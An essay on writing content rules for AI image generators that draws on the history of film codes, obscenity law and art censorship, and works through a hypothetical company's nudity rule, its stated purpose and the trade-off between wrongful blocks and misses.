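# Writing content rules for image generators: lessons from film codes, obscenity law and art censorship

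## The older image codes and how image generators apply rules

An image generator is an AI system that makes or edits pictures or video from a user's request. The companies that run these systems write content rules for them, which state what the generator may and may not produce, and software applies those rules to each request. Film boards, Hollywood studios, courts and museums faced a similar task long before. For more than a century they have tried to settle, often in writing, which images are acceptable, and they disagreed about the wording, about who should decide and about what should happen to people who broke the rules. The main dates, nearly all of them American, are these:

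- 1907: Chicago requires cinema owners to get a permit from the chief of police, under what the Illinois Courts call the country's first censorship law.
- 1912: The British film industry founds the British Board of Film Censors, now the British Board of Film Classification.
- 1915: The U.S. Supreme Court, in *Mutual Film Corporation v. Industrial Commission of Ohio*, upholds Ohio's film board and calls film exhibition "a business pure and simple".
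- 1927: Hollywood's trade association adopts the "Don'ts and Be Carefuls", a list of eleven subjects to avoid and twenty-six to handle with care.
- 1930: The same association adopts the Production Code, the studios' own rules on film content.
- 1934: The association creates the Production Code Administration (PCA) and requires its seal on every film released from 1 July.
- 1957: The U.S. Supreme Court, in *Roth v. United States*, holds that the First Amendment, the constitutional guarantee of free speech, does not protect obscenity.
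- 1968: Age ratings replace the Production Code.
- 1973: The U.S. Supreme Court, in *Miller v. California*, sets the three-part test for obscenity that American courts still use.

### Who decided, and what the penalty was

The Production Code was industry self-regulation, which the studios adopted largely to keep governments out. In 1921 alone, legislators in 37 states had introduced almost a hundred film censorship bills, and the studios could foresee having to cut a different version of each film for each state. In its first years the Code had little force. A small committee of the trade association looked at some 500 films a year, but it could not order a studio to remove anything, and the studios had the final say on appeal. By 1931 the trade press was mocking the Code. From 1934 the Production Code Administration (PCA), under a Catholic layman named Joseph Breen, made the decisions,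 and a film needed its seal before release. The written rules stayed much the same, but breaking them had become expensive. Howard Hughes's western *The Outlaw*, for example, stayed out of cinemas for years because the PCA denied it a certificate.

Under obscenity law, review comes only after someone has sold or mailed a picture. A prosecutor brings a charge, a jury usually decides whether the picture is obscene, and the penalty is a criminal conviction. In *Roth* the jury convicted a New York bookseller on four counts of a 26-count indictment. The *Miller* case began when a restaurant manager in Newport Beach, California, and his mother opened an envelope containing five unrequested, explicit advertising brochures and complained to the police. Appeal judges made the final decision, and for some years they decided picture by picture. Before 1973 the justices of the U.S. Supreme Court could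 not agree on a definition of obscenity, so they reversed convictions whenever five of them, each applying a separate test, thought the material protected. They disposed of thirty-one cases that way. In *Miller* the Court complained that the practice had turned it into "an unreviewable board of censorship for the 50 States".

City and state film boards had the law behind them, like a criminal court, but they practised prior review, checking each film before the public could see it. When Chicago's police refused a permit, the exhibitor had to cut the film or withdraw it, according to *Film Censorship*, in the Encyclopedia of Chicago. Ohio's board passed only films "of a moral, educational or amusing and harmless character", and the state penalized each showing of an unapproved film. Exhibitors could challenge the board's decisions in the Ohio courts.

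No permanent body rules on disputes over exhibited art. A museum's director and trustees choose what to hang, and donors, politicians or visitors press them to take it down. The usual penalty is a cancelled show or lost funding. Occasionally prosecutors bring criminal charges, as they did in Cincinnati in 1990, when they charged the Contemporary Arts Center with obscenity for showing photographs by Robert Mapplethorpe. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Obscenity and Pornography* records that activists marched through the city on the day jury selection began. The jury acquitted the center. A museum board, a crowd and a jury could therefore each judge the same photographs by somewhat different standards.

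### Where a rule acts in an image generator

A hypothetical company runs a general-purpose image generator, open to teachers, advertisers, art students and people making birthday cards. It first drafts this nudity rule: *The generator does not produce images of naked people.* The rule has no effect until engineers build it into the system, which they can do in five places.

The earliest point at which a company can apply a rule is in the training data, the pictures from which the model learns. The company can remove nude pictures before training starts, and a model that has seen few of them will probably draw them badly. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, a safety document from September 2026 for the image generator inside ChatGPT, describes filtering of this kind for explicit material. If the company later decides to allow nudes for medical illustrators, it cannot easily restore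 the ability for them alone.

Next, the company can train a model to decline requests. In many products the user talks to a chat model that passes requests on to the image system, and the chat model can refuse instead. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) counts such refusals as a separate safeguard for the image generator it covers.

The third place is a check on the request, usually by a classifier, which is a model that decides whether a request or an image falls under a content rule. Older classifiers gave little more than a score. Newer ones can be language models, and OpenAI now uses one that it trained to reason about what the user is trying to do. The check considers uploaded pictures and words together, which is important for rules on nudity. A holiday snapshot of a colleague is harmless, and so are the words "change what she is wearing", but together they may be an attempt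 at nudification, which means altering a picture of a real person to make them appear undressed.

The fourth stage is a check on the output, in which a classifier screens the image before the user sees it. This is the only stage with an actual picture to judge. Video needs more checks. For Sora 2, its video generator, OpenAI ran safety models over the prompt, the output frames, a transcript of the audio and written descriptions of the scenes.

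Last, the company can look at what a user has asked for over weeks, have staff review the record, and suspend the account. OpenAI describes suspending people who repeatedly seek help with biological weapons or similar misuse. Of the five layers, this is the only one with a penalty that a studio or a bookseller would have recognised, since the others only withhold a picture and leave the user free to try again.

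How much each layer contributes depends on the subject. For the more precise of the two models in Images 2.5, OpenAI wrote prompts designed to draw out forbidden images and recorded what happened to them:

| Subject of the prompt | Harmless image produced | Blocked | Forbidden image shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violence and gore | 83.1% | 16.3% | 0.64% |
| Sexual content | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% |

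Most prompts for gore ended in a picture that broke no rule, but prompts for sexual content rarely did, and the checks had to stop nearly all of that content. The prompts were hostile, so these figures are weak evidence about ordinary traffic. They do suggest that a company with a nudity rule will rely heavily on its classifiers and should care how they fail.

### Wrongful blocks and misses

A classifier can make two kinds of error. A wrongful block is a refusal of a request or image that the written rule permits. Suppose a pupil asks the invented generator for a naked mole-rat, a nearly hairless burrowing rodent, and the request check refuses because of the word "naked". This is a wrongful block because the draft rule covers only people. A miss is a forbidden image that gets through. Suppose another user asks for "a bathing scene in the style of the Renaissance". The request check passes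 the wording, and the generator produces a picture of several naked bathers. The output check then misclassifies the picture as an old painting and lets it through.

Some annoying refusals result from a badly written rule rather than a wrongful block. If a nursing lecturer asks for an anatomical drawing of an undressed patient and the generator declines, the classifier has applied the draft rule correctly. The U.S. Supreme Court recognized this problem in 1973, when it noted that medical books "necessarily use graphic illustrations" of the body. The rule has to be rewritten to help the lecturer, because a better classifier would still refuse her request.

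Users often can't tell whether a refusal comes from a classifier error or from the policy itself. *The guardrail restrictions are making ChatGPT's image-generation tools almost useless*, a post on OpenAI's user forum, complains that the system sometimes rejected requests to fix a figure's anatomy or to modify the user's own artwork. Those refusals could have had either cause.

Blocking more forbidden images tends to mean refusing more permitted requests. OpenAI (2025) tested its GPT‑4o image generator on thousands of conversations that grew out of testers' attempts to defeat the safeguards. With checks on the request and the output alone, the system produced forbidden output 4.5 per cent of the time and refused permitted requests 5.9 per cent of the time. When the chat model could refuse as well, forbidden output fell to 2.9 per cent, but wrongful refusals rose to 14.4 per cent. Whether that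 trade was worthwhile depends on how bad the missed images were, which these percentages don't measure.

### Where films and generated images differ

A film board could watch a finished work by a known maker, ask the producer what a scene was for, and negotiate cuts. A request check covers only a sentence or two about a picture that does not yet exist, and the user's purpose can only be guessed. An output check does examine a finished image, and the PCA read scripts before shooting began, which is perhaps the closest older practice to checking a prompt. But those scripts came from studios that would soon submit more and had a reputation with the office to protect.

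The PCA judged films that studios made, whereas the company behind an image generator writes the rules, applies them and also produces the picture. It does so at the instruction of a user who may have contributed only a line of text.

Image generators also handle far more material than the early film censors did. The National Board of Censorship, a volunteer body in New York that watched films for the industry from 1909, reported that it had reviewed 7,576 films by September 1914. It forced 53 out of circulation and required cuts in 401. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026), people now create 4 billion images a week with its tools, or about 6,600 a second. In a little over one second, they create as many images as the Board reviewed films in five years. At that volume, even a very good classifier that made only one error in every ten thousand images would make 400,000 errors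 a week.

The decision also has to be quick. Hollywood thought its reviewers slow, and Darryl Zanuck, head of production at Warner Bros., wrote to one of them begging him to hurry, but he was asking for an answer within days or weeks. The fastest of OpenAI's current models can deliver a picture in as little as six seconds, so any check has to fit into about that time, which rules out a human reviewer or a conversation about intent. Speed also helps the user. A studio that lost an argument with the PCA had to cut or reshoot, whereas users whose prompts fail can reword them and try again at once, as many times as they like.

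One reason not to copy the older rules too closely is that generated images have a different audience. When the U.S. Supreme Court upheld film censorship in 1915, it relied partly on the crowds that films drew, "not of adults only, but of children". A generated image is usually seen only by the person who asked for it, but it may spread through a school within hours, and this can't be predicted when the image is made. Film actors had also agreed to appear, whereas users can give a generator a photograph of anyone, without that person's consent.

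The last difference is legal. The First Amendment begins "Congress shall make no law", and the Fourteenth protects the same freedom from "state action", as the U.S. Supreme Court put it in *Roth*, so both restrain governments. In 1952 the Court decided that films had this protection after all, which limited the power of state boards, but a private trade association could still forbid whatever its members agreed to forbid. A company with an image generator is in the same position as the studios. It may ban all nudity, including much that no American legislature could make a crime, and it may change its rules without asking a court, as OpenAI did in 2025. *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*, by a member of OpenAI's staff, describes a move away from "blanket refusals in sensitive areas" towards rules aimed at preventing real-world harm.

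## Stating what harm a rule is meant to prevent

The invented company's draft rule forbids images of naked people and gives no reason. Before improving the wording, the company should write beside the rule who such an image would harm, and how. Staff will need that explanation when they judge pictures nobody foresaw. The word "naked" doesn't settle whether the rule covers a marble statue or a newborn on a hospital leaflet, but a stated harm probably would.

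Lawmakers and film boards have mostly relied on three grounds for forbidding an image: that it corrupts the viewer, offends the public, or injures an identifiable person or group. All three can apply to the same image, but they lead to very different rules.

### Corruption of the viewer

In 1868 an English court had to decide whether an anti-Catholic pamphlet was obscene. *The Confessional Unmasked* consisted of 76 pages of extracts from Catholic theology manuals, and its second half reproduced in detail questions about sex that priests might ask women. The Protestant Electoral Union, a small campaign group, had sent a copy to every member of Parliament and sold tens of thousands more. Mullin (2018), in *Unmasking The Confessional Unmasked*, suspects that the Union cared more about the income than about doctrine.

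*Regina v. Hicklin* produced the best-known statement of the corruption ground. Lord Chief Justice Cockburn asked whether material that might reach people "whose minds are open to such immoral influences" tended "to deprave and corrupt" them. The publisher's intention made no difference. According to Hansard, a speaker told the House of Commons in 1877 that the aim was to stop people's minds "being polluted". British and Canadian courts used the test until 1959, American courts until 1957 and Indian courts until 2014. Britain's replacement statute kept the words "deprave and corrupt" but applies them to the work as a whole and to a significant proportion of its likely audience.

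Hollywood's Production Code used the same justification. Its first general principle, in the trade association's *The Motion Picture Production Code of 1930 (Hays Code)*, was that no picture should "lower the moral standards of those who see it". In a long attached explanation, the drafters argued that a film reaches adults and children, "the cultivated and the rude", at the same time, and shows events that a book could only describe. They also argued that large audiences resist suggestion less than small ones, and that people who admire an actor sympathise more readily with the character. They separated wrongs that repel an audience, such as murder, from those that attract it, such as adultery and daring robberies, and asked for more care with the attractive ones. This theory of how pictures influence people is plausible, and advertisers spend money on similar assumptions.

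The main objection is that the censor never has to show that anyone changed for the worse. *Hicklin* required only a tendency to corrupt, judged by the most impressionable people who might see the work. *Do You Know It When You See It?*, an article in the Texas Law Review, observes that this makes it very easy to find a work obscene, since the court asks whether people open to immoral influence would be immorally influenced. The test also lets the most impressionable reader set the limit for everybody. Michigan convicted a man for selling an adult police officer a book that might corrupt the young, and the U.S. Supreme Court struck down the law in *Butler v. Michigan* (1957).

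"Corruption" means coming to approve of, or do, what the censor thinks is wrong. This harm cannot be defined without relying on the censor's own morals, so a censor can cite it to justify banning almost anything they dislike.

### What the morals ground let into the Production Code

The Code's section on sex forbade "miscegenation", which it defined as sexual relationships between the white and black races. It also forbade "sex perversion or any inference to it", which Hollywood understood to include homosexuality. The reasons appended to the Code for its rules on sex mention neither ban by name.

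Both bans nevertheless follow from its general principles. Films had to present "correct standards of life" and could not create sympathy for breaking the law, "natural or human". In 1930 many American states outlawed interracial marriage, and every state outlawed sex between men. If those relationships were wrong, a film that showed such a couple sympathetically would teach its audience to accept a wrong, which the first principle prohibited. The method did not require anyone to check the premise that these relationships were wrong.

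A drafter who had to name a victim would have struggled to justify a ban on interracial romance in films. Suppose a studio in 1935 proposes a love story between a black man and a white woman. The actors have agreed to appear, the characters are fictional, and the audience has chosen to buy tickets. Some people would certainly take offence, but they could stay at home. The only "harm" left is that some viewers may come to think better of interracial marriage.

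The same list banned scenes of childbirth and any treatment of venereal disease. These bans may well have done more harm than the films would have, because they kept useful health information from a mass audience. The list also banned showing children's sex organs, and that ban can be justified by the harm it prevents, since the child in front of the camera can be hurt. Because the drafters had only a moral purpose to guide them, they gave a protection for children the same status as a racial prohibition.

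One could reply that society itself is the victim. The English judge Lord Devlin argued in *The Enforcement of Morals* that shared morality holds a society together, so the law may defend it. The philosopher Richard Wollheim, in *A Charismatic View of Pornography* (London Review of Books), thought that Devlin exaggerated twice, first by equating a society with the moral rules its ordinary citizens accept, and then by treating any breach of a rule as a threat to the rule's survival. Wollheim complained that, on those assumptions, a private sexual act in a suburban bedroom amounts to treason.

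### Offence to the public

Offence is easier to establish than corruption, because offended people can report it themselves. It can also be more than a trivial complaint about taste. The Williams Committee, a British government inquiry into obscenity, pointed out in the *Offensiveness* chapter of its 1979 report that people live among all sorts of shallow trash and find little of it as upsetting as many find pornography.

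John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* makes the classic case against relying on offence. Wollheim reads it as identifying three dangers. People could use their offence to silence an opinion, or to stop others from trying a different way of living. Most seriously, a moral judgement would gain the force of law merely because the people who held it were upset, without their ever having to defend it. Complaints from white audiences could have brought back the Production Code's ban on interracial romance in this way.

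The Williams Committee accepted offence as a reason for law but limited what it could justify. The offence had to come from pictures rather than words, and from seeing the material or its public display rather than from the thought that somebody else was enjoying it. Reasonable people also had to be likely to share the reaction. Except for film, the law could then restrict only where and how the material was available. Special shops with blank fronts and a warning notice could sell magazines, so that only people who wanted to see them would.

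This limit matters a great deal for image generators, because the user has usually asked for the picture. If an adult requests a nude and views it alone, nobody has seen it by accident. The ground applies when the system puts an unrequested naked figure on a party invitation, or when the company displays users' pictures in a public gallery. It supports defaults, warnings and gallery filters much better than it supports a general ban.

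### Injury to a person or group

If a rule is meant to prevent injury, the drafter has to say who would be injured. When a user nudifies a photograph of a colleague, the victim is the colleague, who may be humiliated or blackmailed. The company can look for evidence that this happens and drop the rule if it finds none.

Older discussions of injury concentrated on people in front of the camera. A generator may need no performers, so some of these injuries may not occur. The U.S. Supreme Court recognised this when it distinguished *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition*, on virtual images of children, from its earlier *Ferber* decision. Generated images can still harm people depicted without their consent, and they can harm groups. A picture that urges violence against a religious minority threatens its members even if it shows none of them.

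Harm to groups is harder to establish, because the injury is spread over many people and no single picture can be shown to have caused it. A company that insists on proof for each image will permit images that together do damage, but if it accepts any plausible account of harm, it can justify banning almost any image it disapproves of. According to *Setting the censorship standard* (Petley, 2009), A.W.B. Simpson, a law professor who sat on the Williams Committee, later concluded that the word "harm" was useful when it meant death, physical injury or loss of property. He thought that broader uses of the word could hide a dispute between competing values.

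### The Williams Committee's attempt

The philosopher Bernard Williams chaired the committee, which a Labour government commissioned in 1977. It started from what it called the harm condition, the principle that the law should not suppress conduct unless someone can show that it harms somebody. In the chapter *Law, morality and the freedom of expression*, the committee noted that almost every witness who discussed matters of principle accepted this condition, but that they disagreed about what counted as harm. Opponents of legal control defined harm narrowly, while supporters included vaguer and more general harms.

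The committee then sorted the alleged harms of pornography. It might hurt the people who took part in making it, its users, or people whom those users went on to attack. It might also offend those who came across it, or damage society as a whole. To justify a ban, the committee wanted proof beyond reasonable doubt that pornography caused harm, and it found no such proof for sexual crime. It suspected that earlier generations had started out sure that pornography should be suppressed, agreed that only harm could justify this, and so "concluded that somehow it must do harm".

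This left the harm done in making the pictures. The committee would have banned pictures whose making appeared to involve the sexual exploitation of anyone under 16 or actual physical injury. It would have restricted the sale and display of other offensive pictures and placed no restrictions on the written word. It also wanted to drop the terms "obscene", "indecent" and "deprave and corrupt" from the law.

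Then the committee's members watched some violent films. They found the sadism extremely disturbing and recommended that a statutory board continue to censor films before release. Petley shows how far this departed from their own standard, under which they had opposed banning magazines without proof of harm. The committee admitted that it had no conclusive evidence that the films were harmful or that they were harmless, but found it "entirely sensible to be cautious". A parliamentary summary in Hansard (1981) describes a similar tension over live sex shows, which the committee also wanted to prohibit.

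In its defence, the committee cited the "extreme vividness and immediacy" of film. The Production Code's drafters had written something similar fifty years earlier. Vividness may be a reason to investigate a medium more carefully, but it isn't evidence of harm. Anyone who writes content rules after a day of looking at an image generator's worst output is likely to be tempted to treat it as evidence.

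The Thatcher government shelved the report, and in July 1980 a Home Office minister said he expected no legislation in that session. The report's distinction between restricting offensive material and prohibiting harmful material is still useful for drafting rules, perhaps more so than its conclusions about particular material.

### R v Butler and the return of the community

In *R. v. Butler and McCord* (1992), Canada's Supreme Court tried to change the basis of an existing obscenity law from morals to harm. The Criminal Code defined a publication as obscene if a dominant characteristic was "the undue exploitation of sex", alone or combined with subjects such as crime or cruelty. Donald Butler, charged with selling obscene material and possessing it for sale, argued that the law violated freedom of expression. The court agreed, but upheld the law as a reasonable limit on that freedom and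 ordered a new trial.

Canadian courts may not uphold an old law by giving it a new purpose, and Parliament had passed this one in 1959, when few people discussed obscenity in terms of women's equality. Justice Sopinka, writing for the majority, held that Parliament had always been concerned with harm. He wrote that moral corruption and harm to society were "inextricably linked", and reasoned that only the understanding of the harm had developed.

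He divided sexual material into three classes. Sex combined with violence would almost always be obscene. Explicit sex that was degrading or dehumanizing could be obscene if the risk of harm was substantial. Other explicit sex would generally be legal unless the makers had used children. He defined harm as predisposing people to antisocial conduct, such as men's physical or mental mistreatment of women. He accepted that nobody had conclusively established a direct link between the material and such conduct. Courts should therefore ask what the community would tolerate others seeing, given the degree of harm that might follow.

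This was a change from *Hicklin*, since a court that followed the judgment could no longer convict a seller merely because a film was explicit. The harm also had a recognisable victim, because the judgment relied on feminist arguments that degrading pornography insults women and encourages men to mistreat them.

In an article also called *R. v. Butler* (1993), the Canadian law professor Richard Moon accepted that those arguments make a strong case for censorship, but objected to how the court used them. He argued that if the community decides what is harmful, a publisher goes to prison because most people believe the material is harmful, whether or not it is. Women are then protected only as long as public opinion supports protecting them. Moon also argued that the test confuses the reasons people support a ban with the reasons that justify one. Crerar, another critic of the judgment, called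 the links it drew between harm, tolerance and types of pornography a judicial sleight of hand.

The words "degrading" and "dehumanizing" left officials plenty of room to act on their own disapproval. Taylor concludes in *Gay and Lesbian Pornography and the Obscenity Laws in Canada* that enforcement after *Butler* fell disproportionately on gay and lesbian material, a complaint that the Little Sisters bookshop later took to the Supreme Court. In *R. v. Labaye* (2005), the court replaced the test of community tolerance with a test of harm. *Reconstitutions of Harm* examines how far judges in later cases have asked for evidence of harm.

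Moon's criticism suggests testing a purpose line by replacing "harmful" with "wrong" and seeing whether any meaning is lost. "Degrading images are harmful to society" becomes "degrading images are wrong", and the two are hard to tell apart. "Nudified photographs expose the people in them to blackmail" can't be rewritten this way, because it doesn't use the word "harmful" and instead makes a specific claim that could turn out to be false.

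### What image generators' rules give as their purpose

Companies now talk about harm almost as universally as the Williams Committee's witnesses did. Microsoft's content policy for Bing Image Creator opens by prohibiting content that can "inflict harm on individuals or society". Some of its more specific rules are meant to prevent harm to obvious victims. The bullying rule protects people whom a user targets with threats or demeaning images, and the hate speech rule protects groups defined by race, religion, disability and similar traits. The deception rule covers false content likely to damage the public interest, such as election misinformation, whose victims are the people it misleads.

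Microsoft gives no such explanation for two other bans. It forbids "adult content" under the heading "Exploitation and Abuse", next to sexual exploitation, although a painting of an invented adult exploits nobody. It also forbids "graphic violence or gore" without saying whom a drawing of a battlefield would harm. The reference to harm to "society" could cover both bans, but it is so broad that it could also have covered the Production Code's list.

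Early rules for image generators were more openly based on offence. OpenAI's 2022 policy for DALL·E 2 had a category called "shocking", which included bodily fluids and obscene gestures. Midjourney, another image service, asked its users that year to avoid visually shocking or disturbing content. "Shocking" describes a viewer's reaction, so the harm these rules address is offence. Preventing offence would justify keeping such pictures out of a shared gallery, where Midjourney's users saw one another's work, but it is a poor reason to refuse a medical student who asks for a picture of a wound.

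OpenAI changed its approach in March 2025, when it added image generation to ChatGPT with its GPT-4o model. Joanne Jang, who then led the company's work on model behaviour, explained the decisions in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*. Her team asked whether its discomfort with a request came from personal preference or from a potential for real-world harm. An earlier model had refused to make a person's eyes look "more Asian" or to make someone heavier. The rule was meant to avoid insulting people, but Jang objected that the refusals implied these features were offensive.

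She applied the same thinking to hate symbols. A total ban on swastikas would remove educational and cultural uses, so OpenAI chose to work on detecting harmful uses. Her essay also discusses what is lost when an image generator refuses a request, which the older codes rarely addressed. She wrote that drafters easily imagine the worst use of a new ability but tend to overlook the jokes, ideas and small pleasures that a ban prevents.

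The essay doesn't define real-world harm or set a standard of proof, so "potential for harm" could be read as broadly as it was by the witnesses of 1979. OpenAI "decided to play it safe" for minors, which may be right but differs from the standard it used elsewhere. Harm was probably not the company's only consideration. The Decoder's *OpenAI outlines new image generation rules for ChatGPT* noted that xAI, a competitor, imposed fewer restrictions and might be putting pressure on OpenAI.

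OpenAI's published rules reflect much of what Jang described. *Creating images and videos in line with our policies* (2025), in the version dated 22 July, forbids editing pictures of a real person without that person's explicit consent, and creating images to impersonate, harass or intimidate people. These are injury rules with a clear victim. The editing rule is stricter than Jang's essay, which proposed an opt-out list for people the model could depict, because it requires the user to get permission first instead of leaving the person to object.

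The safety page for OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0* likewise identifies a new danger, which is that greater realism allows more convincing deepfakes of real people, places or events, including sexual and political deepfakes. But the company's September 2026 tests of Images 2.5 still sorted forbidden pictures under headings such as sexual content and gore, which describe what a picture shows without specifying who it hurts.

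### A purpose line for the nudity rule

The invented company can now write the missing line:

*Purpose: to protect real people from the humiliation and blackmail that can follow from naked or sexual images made without their consent, and to spare users nudity they did not ask for.*

The first half rests on injury and can justify a prohibition. The second rests on offence, and following Williams it justifies only a restriction. The company has left corruption out. Had it chosen a single ground, the rule would have treated these requests quite differently:

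| Picture | Corruption | Offence | Injury |
|---|---|---|---|
| A colleague's photograph, altered to show her naked | Forbid | Keep out of public view | Forbid |
| The same photograph, altered to show her in underwear | Probably forbid | Keep out of public view | Forbid |
| A nude of an invented adult, for an art student | Forbid | Allow in private | Allow |
| An anatomical drawing, for a nursing lecturer | Doubtful | Allow in private | Allow |
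| An unrequested naked figure on a birthday card | Forbid | Prevent | Allow |

The rule in the corruption column could have been even stricter. The Production Code stated that a nude's beauty did not make it moral and that the plot could never make nudity necessary. It also warned that silhouettes and transparent fabrics were often more suggestive than bare skin. A company that took this view would have to extend its rule to many pictures of clothed people.

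One case in the injury column is debatable. Suppose a user makes a nude image from someone's photograph, looks at it once and deletes it, and the person in the photograph never finds out. Some would say no injury has occurred, while others would call making the image a violation in itself. The company doesn't have to settle this, because such an image may not stay private, and the damage if it spreads is severe and hard to undo.

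The company may also want to stay out of the pornography business to please advertisers or app stores. If so, it should state this commercial reason as a separate purpose. If it calls the reason "harm", staff will look for victims when there are none, and evidence that nobody is being hurt will never change the rule, because the rule doesn't depend on harm.

Writing down the purpose shows that the draft rule is both too broad and too narrow. It blocks the lecturer's drawing, which harms nobody, and allows the picture of the colleague in her underwear because she isn't naked.

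## Choosing between lists, standards, multi-part tests and graded scales

The purpose line identifies whom the nudity rule protects, but reviewers and classifiers still need wording they can compare with a picture. The company could list the body parts the generator must not show, or it could forbid "indecent" pictures and let reviewers work out what that covers. Film boards and courts tried both, and most ended up with a mixture, usually after their first attempt failed.

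In law, a bright-line rule depends on a fact that an observer can check, such as whether a nipple is visible. A standard uses a general description, such as "patently offensive", and leaves people to judge what fits it. The older codes often contained both, sometimes in one sentence.

### Lists of forbidden subjects

In 1927 Hollywood's trade association resolved that eleven subjects would not appear in its members' films, "irrespective of the manner in which they are treated". Digital History's *Film Censorship*, a University of Houston page, reproduces these "Don'ts", which included the illegal drug trade, scenes of childbirth and ridicule of the clergy. Another twenty-six subjects, the "Be Carefuls", could appear if the studio took special care over how it showed them. These included arson, surgical operations, the use of the flag and "excessive or lustful kissing", particularly when one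 of the pair was the villain.

A studio committee compiled the list from subjects that local censor boards had already challenged. Studios could use it to predict what censors in Chicago or Ohio would cut, but it gave no reasons for the cuts.

Some items also required judgment. Anybody can tell whether a scene shows a birth, but the list banned nudity only if it was "licentious or suggestive". A viewer has to decide that from how the director has treated the scene, even though the resolution had just declared the treatment irrelevant.

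The British board started with much less. According to The Bioscope's *What the censor saw* (2012), its two rules prohibited nudity and showing the living figure of Christ. Otherwise, examiners judged for themselves what would offend an audience. In the first year they looked at 7,488 films and rejected 22 outright. By 1916, the board's president, T. P. O'Connor, could name 43 grounds for cutting a film when he gave evidence to an inquiry into cinema-going.

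O'Connor's list was a record of past decisions. According to the BBFC, as the board is now known, he took the grounds from its annual reports for 1913 to 1915, and the board had no written code at the time. Some entries overlapped, such as "Nude figures", "Unnecessary exhibition of under-clothing" and "Bathing scenes passing the limits of propriety". Others were whole subjects, such as "Relations of capital and labour", which on its face covers any film about a strike. Several entries came from the war, including one on incidents that might disparage Britain's allies. Another protected the reputation of British officers in India.

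Lists that grow in this way predictably go out of date. Each entry records a picture that once caused trouble, and nobody has a reason to remove it. New kinds of picture are permitted until someone complains about them. For example, a list of forbidden photographs written in 1990 would probably not have mentioned software that turns an ordinary photo of a colleague into a fake nude.

After 1948 the British board's secretary, Arthur Watkins, and its president, Sidney Harris, had examiners consider three broad questions: whether a film was likely to impair the public's moral standards, whether it would offend "reasonably minded" audiences, and how it would affect children. Those questions could cover all forty-three grounds and many others. They gave producers almost no idea what would pass, which may be why many asked for the board's advice on their scripts before filming.

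### Principles with applications

The Production Code of 1930 combined general standards with a list of specific rules. It began with three general principles, followed by "particular applications" under twelve headings, from crimes against the law to "repellent subjects". A film that followed every application could still be rejected under a principle.

*The Production Code of the Motion Picture Industry (1930-1967)*, a website that collates successive versions of the Code, shows that the applications mixed different kinds of rule. The costume heading had four clauses. The first was nearly a bright line: complete nudity was "never permitted", even in silhouette. The second allowed undressing scenes only where "essential to the plot", so a reviewer had to know the story. The third banned "indecent or undue exposure", and the fourth applied much the same standard to dancing costumes.

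A longer version of the 1930 text, which Digital History also reproduces, tried to replace the word "undue" with a list of body parts. Films could never show the genitals or a woman's breasts bare, under transparent material or clearly outlined by a garment. Legs, arms, shoulders and backs could be bare if the plot needed it, but not merely to give the picture "punch". A reviewer could apply most of these rules by looking at a still frame, without any moral theory, but the last rule again depended on the film-maker's motive.

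The Code's rule on the illegal drug trade changed form three times. From 1930 the Code stated that the trade "must never be presented". In September 1946 the association replaced this ban with a standard, under which a film could show the trade if it did not "stimulate curiosity" about drugs. The flat ban returned in March 1951. In December 1956 the association replaced it with six conditions, any one of which made a portrayal unacceptable. A film could not show details of how people obtained or took drugs, for instance, or suggest that the habit was easily broken.

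In 1934 the profanity clause named a few words and added "other profane or vulgar expressions". In 1939 the association attached a long list that included "cripes", "alley cat" when applied to a woman, and "nuts" except when it meant crazy. It still described the list as "not limited to" those words, so a screenwriter who avoided all of them couldn't be sure a script would be approved.

All this wording needed interpretation. filmindia (1940), an Indian film magazine that reprinted the Code, reported that the PCA wrote 26,808 opinions interpreting it between 1934 and 1938, or nearly fifteen a day. The Code fitted on a few pages, and most of what a studio needed to know was in those opinions.

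### Standards that depend on the judge

New York's film law left even more to the censor. The state's education department had to license a film unless it was "obscene, indecent, immoral, inhuman, sacrilegious", or likely to corrupt morals or incite crime. On 30 November 1950 the department licensed the Italian film *The Miracle* with English subtitles. The film ran for about eight weeks in New York City and drew hundreds of letters and telegrams for and against it. The Board of Regents, which headed the department, then watched the film, found it "sacrilegious" and had the licence withdrawn in February 1951.

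The department's own officials had approved the same film under the same word, "sacrilegious", less than three months earlier. New York's highest court thought there was "nothing mysterious" about the term, which it took to mean that no religion should be treated with contempt, mockery, scorn or ridicule. A dissenting judge, Stanley Fuld, read the majority's various definitions to mean that a film was sacrilegious if it offended the religious beliefs of any group.

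In *Joseph Burstyn, Inc. v. Wilson* (1952), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down New York's ban on "sacrilegious" films. It wrote that the state's definition of the word left the censor "adrift upon a boundless sea" of conflicting religious views, with no charts except those of "the most vocal and powerful orthodoxies". Even a careful and tolerant censor, it reasoned, would end up favouring some religions over others. The Court held that a state has no legitimate interest in protecting religions from distasteful views that is strong enough to justify banning a film in advance. It therefore didn't need to decide the distributor's separate argument that the word was unconstitutionally vague.

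A private company faces no such constitutional limit, but it can have the same practical problem. A busy reviewer applying an undefined word will tend to decide that it covers whatever people are complaining about.

Twelve years later the Supreme Court ruled that *Les Amants*, a French film directed by Louis Malle, was not obscene. Ohio had prosecuted Nico Jacobellis for showing it. According to *Jacobellis v. Ohio*, an encyclopedia article from Middle Tennessee State University, Justice Potter Stewart thought that only "hard-core pornography" could be obscene. He declined to define the term further and doubted that he could ever do so intelligibly, but he wrote the now-famous line "I know it when I see it" and added that this film "is not that".

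Stewart's line describes a real ability, although people usually quote it as a joke and he came to dread it as his epitaph. People often sort pictures quite consistently without being able to explain how. But nobody else can use one person's ability to do this. A cinema owner in Ohio could not consult Stewart before booking a film, and the other justices could judge the same film differently.

### The three parts of the Miller test

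In 1973 the U.S. Supreme Court tried to divide the judgement into pieces. Under *Miller v. California* a work is obscene only if it meets all three of these conditions:

- (a) "the average person, applying contemporary community standards", would conclude that the work as a whole appeals to the prurient interest, which California's statute described as a shameful or morbid interest in nudity, sex or excretion;
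- (b) the work depicts or describes, "in a patently offensive way", sexual conduct that the applicable state law specifically defines;
- (c) considered as a whole, the work has no "serious literary, artistic, political, or scientific value".

A defendant needs to defeat only one part of the test. A very explicit film with serious artistic value is not obscene, however offensive the jury finds it. A film of people being dismembered is not obscene either, because part (b) covers only sexual conduct.

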